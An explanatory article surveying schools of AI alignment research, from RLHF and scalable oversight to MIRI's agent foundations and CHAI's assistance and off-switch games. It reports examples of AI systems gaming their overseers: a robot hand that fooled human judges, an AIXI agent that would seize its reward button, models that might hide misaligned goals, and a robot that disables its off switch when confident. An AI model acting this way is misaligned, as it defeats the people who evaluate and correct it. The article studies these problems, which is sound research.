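# Schools of thought in AI alignment research, and the labs and researchers behind them

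## What a school of alignment research is

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about that definition, about what future AI will look like, and about which kinds of evidence count. They have split into schools over these disagreements, and outsiders know many of the schools by the name of a founder or an employer.

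These systems are mostly neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little so that the output scores better on a measure the developers have chosen. The developers don't write the resulting behaviour down as rules, and it is hard to work out from the parameters. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text largely from the internet.

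*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025; current edition September 2026), shows how a language model behaves if training stops after pretraining. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order and a deadline under an internet gambling law, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

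That difference is a small case of the alignment problem. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting the text of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The same problem arises whenever someone has to write a goal down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The designers would have to calculate the robot's reward from its sensor readings, and any simple formula would capture the task only roughly. Training could then produce a robot that earns a high reward without scrambling the egg well.

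### Three senses of "alignment"

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) ask anyone who uses the word "alignment" to specify what has to match what. They find three common answers.

Task reliability is the simplest definition of alignment. An AI is aligned in this sense if its measurable behaviour on a task matches what its developer intended. A chatbot that invents a fact fails this standard, and so does a vision model that describes a picture wrongly.

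Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs in deployment create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that reliably maximises clicks, as its designers intended, is still misaligned in this sense if it feeds addiction or polarisation.

Takeover avoidance concerns what a system is optimising for. Jha and colleagues call a model misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". That definition is broader than the label, since a trading program that rigged a market would meet it. The researchers behind it have the narrower fear that a system much more capable than its makers will pursue a goal they never meant it to have, and will hide this for as long as they could still correct it.

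The goal of avoiding an AI takeover came first. Jha and colleagues trace the worry about takeover to Alan Turing in 1951, and find that the phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016 in work on advanced future systems. Companies and academics later used the phrase for other purposes. Most of the named schools, including agent foundations and debate, grew out of the concern about takeover. Much of the work that companies now call alignment is closer to task reliability.

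The senses can also conflict. If developers reduce a model's tendency to make things up, that is a gain for social judiciousness, because the model spreads less misinformation. But a researcher worried about takeover may object to the same improvement unless other precautions come with it, since a model that understands its situation better is also better able to deceive the people watching it. This argument is only conceptual so far, and Jha and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether reducing fabrication does increase a model's capacity to scheme, and by how much.

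### RLHF, the common baseline

Most other alignment methods are easiest to understand by comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Earlier researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings, but in small or simple settings. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks. Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind.

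The method replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. An agent starts by acting at random in a video game or a simulated robot body. Periodically, a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and the person compares new clips as its behaviour changes. These steps all run at the same time.

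The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for two outputs (for a clip, the sum of the scores at each step). If A scores 1 more than B, e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

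To fit the reward model, the algorithm penalises it for each recorded comparison by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when the person chooses B, so the scores change more after a choice the model rated less likely. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for lapses of attention by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 73% to about 71%.

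In the main demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), while the agent accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. Results on other tasks were mixed. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports better-than-human driving in the Atari game Enduro and outright failure in Qbert and Breakout.

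Two of the failures matter for later work. When human feedback stopped early in training, an agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely, because the reward model overestimated the value of situations that no person had judged. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging the clips into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI addressed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could estimate depth.

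Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to written instructions of all kinds, after others had tried it on narrower tasks such as summarising. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked competing outputs. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the language model towards higher reward, producing InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense.

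RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a language model after its initial training. Lambert describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be verified, and companies have built further methods on top of it. He also stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so training a model too hard to maximize it makes the model worse.

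### A file too long to read

Reviewing a clinical trial is a harder job than a backflip. Suppose a regulator has an AI system read a 2,000-page trial file and report whether the drug is safe. The overseer is the person or system that judges the AI's output and supplies the training signal. Here, it is a doctor who cannot read the whole file. The AI drafts two reports. One is fluent and reassuring but omits a cluster of liver injuries recorded in an appendix. The other mentions the injuries but is heavily hedged and tedious to read.

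If doctors in this position choose the fluent report 73 times in 100, the reward model will learn to score it about 1 point higher, and training will produce more reports like it. The arithmetic is the same whether the doctors checked the evidence or just liked the prose. The robot hand posed the same problem, but there white lines helped people judge the hand's position, and nobody knows what would similarly help doctors judge these reports.

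Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it. Our doctor cannot confidently do either. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem by seeking methods that let an overseer judge work too long or too hard to check unaided. One proposal, amplification, would split the file among copies of an AI assistant and let the doctor combine their findings. Another, debate, would have the doctor watch two AI systems argue about the file. Interpretability researchers would rather look inside the model than rely on its report.

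### Agenda, school, lab, person

Each of those proposals belongs to an agenda, which is a research programme with a stated problem, a method and an account of how success would make AI safer. A school is a group of researchers who share an agenda's assumptions and standards of evidence, whether or not they work at the same lab.

RLHF by itself is not an agenda. Gavin Leech's Shallow Review of 2023, the first in a series of annual surveys of technical AI safety, calls it "not really an agenda, but part of agendas". The review files RLHF under "prosaic alignment", a term for work that assumes advanced AI will be built with methods much like today's. The entry names several companies that do this work. Leech had not seen any of them state a theory of why it should help, so the entry supplies one. That theory includes some large assumptions, such as that progress will be smooth and that deception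 is hard for a model to learn.

A lab also need not correspond to a single school. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including one for interpretability under Chris Olah and one for control, the attempt to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its users. The lab's researchers work from different assumptions. Those on the control team plan for a model that is already misaligned, while much of the training work is meant to prevent misalignment. The survey finds many safety teams at OpenAI but no public alignment agenda. It also quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how little he directs his researchers: "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

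Researchers change labs, and sometimes they continue the same agenda at the new one. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, co-led the InstructGPT team at OpenAI in 2022, and by 2025 headed a team called Scalable Alignment at Anthropic. Christiano, who co-wrote both papers, had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared. There he took up a different problem, how to get a model to report the information it has. Using "OpenAI" or "Christiano" as shorthand for RLHF would therefore have become inaccurate within a few years.

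### Four maps of the field

Newcomers usually meet these schools through somebody's overview. Four such overviews sort the same research by four different principles.

Neel Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, written in 2021 shortly after he began an internship at DeepMind, sorts research by motivation. It separates work that addresses a particular story of how AI causes a catastrophe from work on a plan for building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks). Its other categories are "robustly good" approaches, which seem useful whatever goes wrong, conceptual work to reduce confusion, and the recruitment of more researchers. Readers can use the scheme to understand why someone would pursue a given paper's research. It works less well for a group that shares a method but not a motive, and Nanda himself notes that people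 often agree on how to advance interpretability for very different reasons. He has since marked the draft "extremely out of date".

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, 2022) sorts alignment research mostly by organisation. Most of its table's 24 rows are organisations, four are individual academics, and a few are ideas, such as "Selection Theorems", that one or two people had taken up but no institution had. The format works well for a small group with one project. It works less well for DeepMind, whose "Problem Focus" entry begins with "Many", and for Anthropic, whose entry ends in a question mark.

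The Shallow Reviews sort research by agenda. The third and latest edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and distinguishes about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, what holds an agenda together is similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas range from Anthropic's tightly organised work on circuits to a vast, leaderless effort to improve models by adjusting their outputs. The reviewers allow people and papers to appear in several places, and they describe the 2025 categories as "less charisma-based" than before and more about the type of solution. They also gave the big companies their own section, which adds a second classification, by employer.

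Jha and colleagues sort research into three categories by what is to be aligned to what, leaving out people and organisations. Their scheme grew from an informal list of six meanings of "alignment" by Grietzer and Jha, who wanted to retire the word. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reproduces that list. Three categories are easier to remember than six or seventy, and they show conflicts of purpose that the other maps hide, but they are too coarse to distinguish amplification from debate.

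RLHF has a different address on each map.

| Map | Sorts by | Where RLHF falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Motivation | Closest to the threat model "you get what you measure" |
| Larsen and Lifland | Organisation | OpenAI, with related work under Anthropic |
| Shallow Reviews | Agenda | "Prosaic alignment" in 2023, "iterative alignment" from 2024 |
| Jha and colleagues | What must match what | Task reliability |

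The change of name in the third row was unrelated to the research. The reviewers decided that a category should have a name its members would accept, and doubted that "prosaic" qualified. The last row is more surprising, because RLHF originated partly in takeover avoidance. The 2017 paper presented its work as a step towards addressing worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and cited Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known writers on losing control of advanced AI. Jha and colleagues classify InstructGPT by the problem the paper describes, which is a model that fails to do what its users ask.

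Nanda's own place in these classifications has changed. His draft classes interpretability as a robustly good approach. The 2023 Shallow Review lists him under "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, which aims to completely reconstruct the algorithms a network has learned. Two years later, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists him under an agenda that works on concrete safety problems with lighter tools "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering", and the companies section also lists him under Google DeepMind. The lists of names are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a new label can reflect a change in the reviewers' thinking as much as in the researcher's. In this case Nanda had changed course too, and he is the first author of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which is among DeepMind's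 publications for the year.

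## Agent foundations and embedded agency

Agent foundations studies the mathematics of what goals, decisions and reasoning are for an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of its world. These are more basic questions than those of RLHF, which starts from a system that engineers can already train and tries to train it better. Most of the work in agent foundations involves no neural network. The school grew up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers usually explain their subject by contrasting embedded agents with an ideal agent that nobody could build.

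### AIXI, an agent outside its world

That agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees. At step k, with m as the last step, it picks its action by this rule:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

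In the formula, U is a universal computer, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum runs over every program that would turn AIXI's actions into a given series of observations and rewards, weighting each by 2^(−ℓ(q)). A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so AIXI gives simpler explanations more weight. The rest of the formula averages over what the environment might do up to step m, assuming that AIXI will take its best action at every later turn.

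No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful as a standard because, under some assumptions, mathematicians can prove that it does reasonably well in every environment a computer could simulate.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, is smaller than her world, can study and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the same difference more formally. AIXI treats its own way of choosing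 actions as fixed, so that nothing in the environment can overwrite it, whereas a real machine runs on hardware that somebody can unplug or rewire.

### Four problems for an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four problems, which they regard as views of a single one.

Decision theory for embedded agents deals with choices that are themselves part of the world and that others may predict. "Embedded Agency" gives an example in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true estimate. If Alice holds a low card, showing it brings p to 0, so she loses nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she has one, for an average loss of 50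 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half every time and she loses 25 cents. An agent that waits to see its card and then picks the best action will show every low card, which is the worse policy on average. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the agent to follow the policy it would have committed to beforehand. This works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

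Embedded world-models are the next difficulty. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives more probability to those that predict well. Most theorems about such reasoners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the list. Emmy can't store even one complete description of her world, since it would have to include her. One guarantee still holds without realizability. If a hypothesis starts with probability π, the reasoner's total prediction loss exceeds that hypothesis's own loss by at most log(1/π), which is 10 bits for a prior of 1/1,024. But the reasoner's probabilities may oscillate forever, and the known proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability.

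Sometimes no correct model can exist, as when a mapmaker must draw the final route of a road but the builders will read the map and deliberately choose a different route. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided some paradoxes of this kind with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that consult the same device. It answers at random wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents that use the oracle can model one another as ordinary parts of the world, but they still need unlimited computing power.

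Robust delegation is the problem of handing a goal to a more capable agent, such as a new machine or one's own future self. If AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button, AIXI will do better by seizing the button than by working out what they want. The robot hand that fooled its judges in the 2017 RLHF experiments did something similar by accident. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a partial remedy. It takes a set of actions that people trust, on which the measured score is wrong by at most c on average, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction f. In the worst case, all the error is in that top fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.02, this limit is 0.2 for the top tenth and 2 for the top hundredth. The quantilizer's designers must still find the trusted set and estimate c, and a quantilizer that builds a successor has no special reason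 to make it a quantilizer too.

Subsystem alignment concerns the danger that a part of an agent will pursue a different goal from the agent's own. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a process whose only aim is to make money, and that process might propose a plan that looks merely profitable but would destroy the world. An agent can also create such a process unintentionally, because any search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that itself pursues a goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named such a program a "mesa-optimizer" in 2019. For example, a search that rewards making pizza might find a system whose goal is to knead dough, which scores well until it is moved to a kitchen with a different menu. This part of the theory bears most directly on neural networks, because training a network is a search of this kind.

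### The five-and-ten problem

The trouble with decisions arises even in a smaller puzzle. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the code of its simple universe, which gives the agent whichever bill it takes.

Let A be the agent's action and U the payout. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the procedure looks sensible and one would expect it to find no proof favouring the $5.

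The argument turns on one sentence, P: "If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0."

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. In that case A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is false only when A is 10 and U isn't 0. Since A isn't 10, the conditional holds, whatever it claims about U.
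4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent knows its own code and can prove this too.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", □(□P → P) → □P.
6. A proof of P therefore exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. P is true, and so is the more natural sentence that ends in U = 10, because the condition in both is never met. The agent needed a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if it had taken the $10, and ordinary "if" doesn't supply one. More thinking won't help, because believing that the $10 is worthless leads the agent to take the action that makes the belief true.

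A similar problem arises with probabilities. An agent certain that it won't take the $10 gives that action probability 0, so calculating the expected payoff given that action means dividing 0 by 0.

There are several possible repairs, but each has a problem. The agent could search for proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds. That works here, but if the universe is replaced with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be spurious. The designer could make the agent uncertain whether its hardware is working properly. Then an agent that always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and avoid the right-hand path for that reason alone. Or the agent could occasionally take a random action and learn from the result. Demski and Garrabrant object to this with the example of a security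 guard whose employer can read the guard's source code. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished and teach the guard that stealing is profitable, even though the employer would never hire a guard who stole as a matter of policy.

### Logical induction

The agent in that puzzle can rely only on what it has proved, whereas people also judge how likely unproven mathematical claims are. They may think a conjecture is probably true, or give some distant digit of π a one in ten chance of being a 7. Probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of whatever implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian must already be certain of it.

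*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for 75% confidence. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, and traders buy and sell at those prices while a slow theorem prover releases a growing list of proved sentences. A trader is any strategy that a computer can produce for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

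The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Each day, they value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that basic logic allows, given the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the prover proves it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day is never down more than $5. From day 10 every share is worth $1, and after 1,000 days the trader is up $500 and still gaining, so the market fails the criterion. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, a trader might buy ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and are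 worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

The main theorem is that for any theorem prover of this kind, a computer can calculate a series of prices that meets the criterion. The construction combines all the traders into one, adding a few more each day, and finds prices at which the combined trader can't make unlimited money. This works because traders' orders must, by definition, change smoothly with the prices. For example, a sentence can state that its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying it at 49 cents to selling it at 50, no price would balance the market. With smooth orders, the buying always stops at some price in between.

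Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of guarantees from this one criterion. Each price converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and in the limit the prices form a consistent set of probabilities. If a series of theorems can be generated efficiently, the market comes to price them near $1, often long before the prover reaches them. If the digits of π really are hard to predict, it comes to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7. It also comes to price claims about its own current prices accurately, and to give its later prices more weight than its present ones.

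*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the result the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and explains why its prices are more than bets on what somebody will prove. A sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted still gets a probability above 0, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to 1.

Even so, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, presents it as a partial solution. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can calculate how long it takes to become accurate. A user can't direct it to a particular problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It generates theories only by running through every possible pattern, which doesn't explain how Einstein arrived at his explanation of Mercury's orbit.

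Logical induction also leaves the five-and-ten problem unsolved. In 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. Once it was proved, standard logic let anything follow from its being false. A logical inductor likewise ends up giving the theorem's falsehood a probability of 0, and nothing guarantees that its beliefs about what would follow are reasonable. An agent needs reasonable beliefs of this kind to evaluate an action it can prove it won't take.

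### MIRI from mathematics to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In 2013 it took its present name, stopped running conferences and turned to mathematics. That year Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about how an agent could trust the successors it builds, and Fallenstein wrote up the five-and-ten problem. Nate Soares, who became executive director in 2015, and Fallenstein set out the programme in a technical agenda. They called for theories of decision-making, logical uncertainty and an agent's trust in its successors before anyone built a system that needed them. Scott Garrabrant led the work on logical induction, and he and Abram Demski then grouped the open problems under the name "embedded agency".

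People outside MIRI's staff also contributed to this research. Garrabrant and colleagues thank members of MIRI's summer programme and of volunteer groups, along with Christiano, Jan Leike and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. Christiano and Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, had both already written on agent foundations with MIRI researchers. Leike worked with Taylor and Fallenstein on reflective oracles in 2016.

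In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because it feared helping others build dangerous systems. *Embedded Agency* appeared publicly at about the same time, so the restriction never covered the whole school. Two years later MIRI said that the new lines of research it had kept private had not gone as it hoped. Outsiders could not check that judgement or build on whatever had worked.

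MIRI still had 11 research staff in 2022, by Larsen and Lifland's count, working on mathematics to clear up confusion about goals, agency and optimisation. In January 2024 the institute changed course again. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they put policy and public communication ahead of research to seek an international halt to the most advanced AI development. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* described MIRI at the end of that year as "a policy org now". The institute's agent-foundations researchers left to continue their work independently or elsewhere. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

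### Where the problems went

The mathematical research continued after its institution ended. Kosoy's programme is the most developed. She and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a way of learning without assuming realizability. While an ordinary Bayesian assigns a single probability to each event, an infra-Bayesian agent may hold a set of probability distributions. It ranks its options by how well each does under the least favourable distribution in the set.

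Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. It can take $4 for certain or a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. A Bayesian agent that settles on 50% values the ticket at $5 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case, a 30% chance of rain, so it values the ticket at $3 and takes the $4. In return for this caution, the agent can use partial hypotheses, which cover only some features of the world and which it needs if it is too small to model everything.

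Wyeth and Hutter draw on a result about endless strings of 0s and 1s in which every second digit repeats the one before and an adversary chooses the others. A person spots the rule almost at once, but the universal mixture of programs, the kind AIXI uses, may never come to rely on it. Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict, which is the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world. They prove that this variant can fail to learn an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back as its reward.

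The failure may never happen in practice, because the proof needs an adversary to pick the actions and the agent might never pick such a sequence itself. A standard correction to the probabilities also restores learning in any environment without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter think that MIRI's reflective oracles offer a better repair, and they call the resulting version of AIXI "perhaps underappreciated". Both work outside MIRI, Wyeth at the University of Waterloo and Hutter at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University.

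Kosoy's work has entered the mainstream literature on learning theory. In 2025, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published her paper on bandits, problems in which a learner keeps choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The Conference on Learning Theory accepted another of her papers in 2026. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites both papers and her alignment agenda. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to agents and claims the advantage stated in its title. An agent designed around the worst case should do well on that measure, so the result is better evidence that the theory can be implemented than that the worst case is the right thing to care about.

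Researchers with different methods took up other problems on the list. In his work on natural abstractions, for instance, John Wentworth studies how everyday concepts relate to the underlying physics.

### Does any of this apply to trained networks?

Critics say the theory describes the wrong kind of object. A language model doesn't search for proofs about its own source code, and nobody wrote down a utility function for it. The theorems assume unlimited computing power or hold only after an unlimited time, so they make no predictions that an engineer could test soon. Larsen put the chance that logic and decision theory turn out useful for alignment at under 10%. He was writing about the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, but his estimate also applies to most of what MIRI published.

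Demski and Garrabrant expected the complaint. They imagine a programmer who objects that a theorist's model would be far too slow to run. The theorist replies that the model was never meant to be run, and that its purpose is to explain something that faster programs also do. For them, the puzzle shows that nobody can yet say what it means to choose well, even when everything about the situation is known, and that any method for making an AI choose well has the same gap. They aren't worried that a future machine will actually take the smaller bill. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, the source of AIXI's weighting of programs, as a precedent. The theory is impossible to compute, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now routine in machine learning. In 2016 they hoped that logical induction would also lead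 to practical methods, and left that as a question for experiment.

The reply is stronger for some of the four problems than for others. Mesa-optimizers are a practical concern for anyone who trains a large network. So is Goodhart's law, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss: a measure can track what people want over the ordinary range but stop tracking it under heavy optimisation. This happens when developers train a model too hard on a reward model. But both ideas reached other schools as informal arguments, and neither depends on Löb's theorem or a market in sentences. The case for the more mathematical results still rests largely on the precedent of Solomonoff.

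People take the $10 without any theory of counterfactuals, and both sides can also use this as evidence. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making does something nobody yet understands. A critic can infer that a capable system doesn't need the theory, and trained networks seem to support that. The disagreement is then about how much assurance people need before they rely on a system more capable than themselves. Engineers can leave the puzzle alone if testing the system's behaviour is enough, but if they need to know why it will keep behaving well in untested situations, they will need some account of how it chooses. MIRI's change of strategy in 2024 doesn't settle the matter, because its leaders were judging how much time was left and never said they had been asking the wrong questions.

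## Assistance games and uncertainty about what people want

AIXI would seize its reward button because reward is its only goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed instead that a machine should try to satisfy a person's preferences and start out unsure what they are. His group there, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), has developed this idea since 2016, mostly through a mathematical model called an assistance game.

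### Two players with one payoff

The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. A robot that watched a person every morning could work out that she likes coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in relying on this method alone. Taken literally, it would produce a robot that wants coffee for itself. It also assumes that the person behaves as she would if nobody were watching, but making coffee as efficiently as possible would teach the robot less than explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee.

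Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human H and a robot R. At the start, chance picks a state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the human sees the actual one. At each step t, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ). The best pair of strategies maximises

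E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the robot's reward depends on θ, it has a reason to find out what θ is, and the human has a reason to teach it. Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a similar game in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the environment, so their model had no place for teaching.

In one example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the human considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each would be worth 1. But anyone with θ above 0.5 would do the same, so the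 robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to her. If people instead make one of each whenever they value the two almost equally, and the robot knows this, she makes one of each. She loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

This works only if the robot knows what she would have done with other preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire strategy. A robot with a wrong idea of how people choose can therefore misinterpret an action it observed accurately.

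### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutting a machine down. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to the human by announcing the action and leaving them free to press the switch.

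Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A human who knows the true value will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human has information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

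People make mistakes, though. If the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, she allows a good action with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Deferring is still the best option, but it is now worth only 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. If the robot becomes 90% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 7 and deferring 5.7, so it acts without asking.

| Robot's confidence | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
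|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 7 | 0 | 5.7 |

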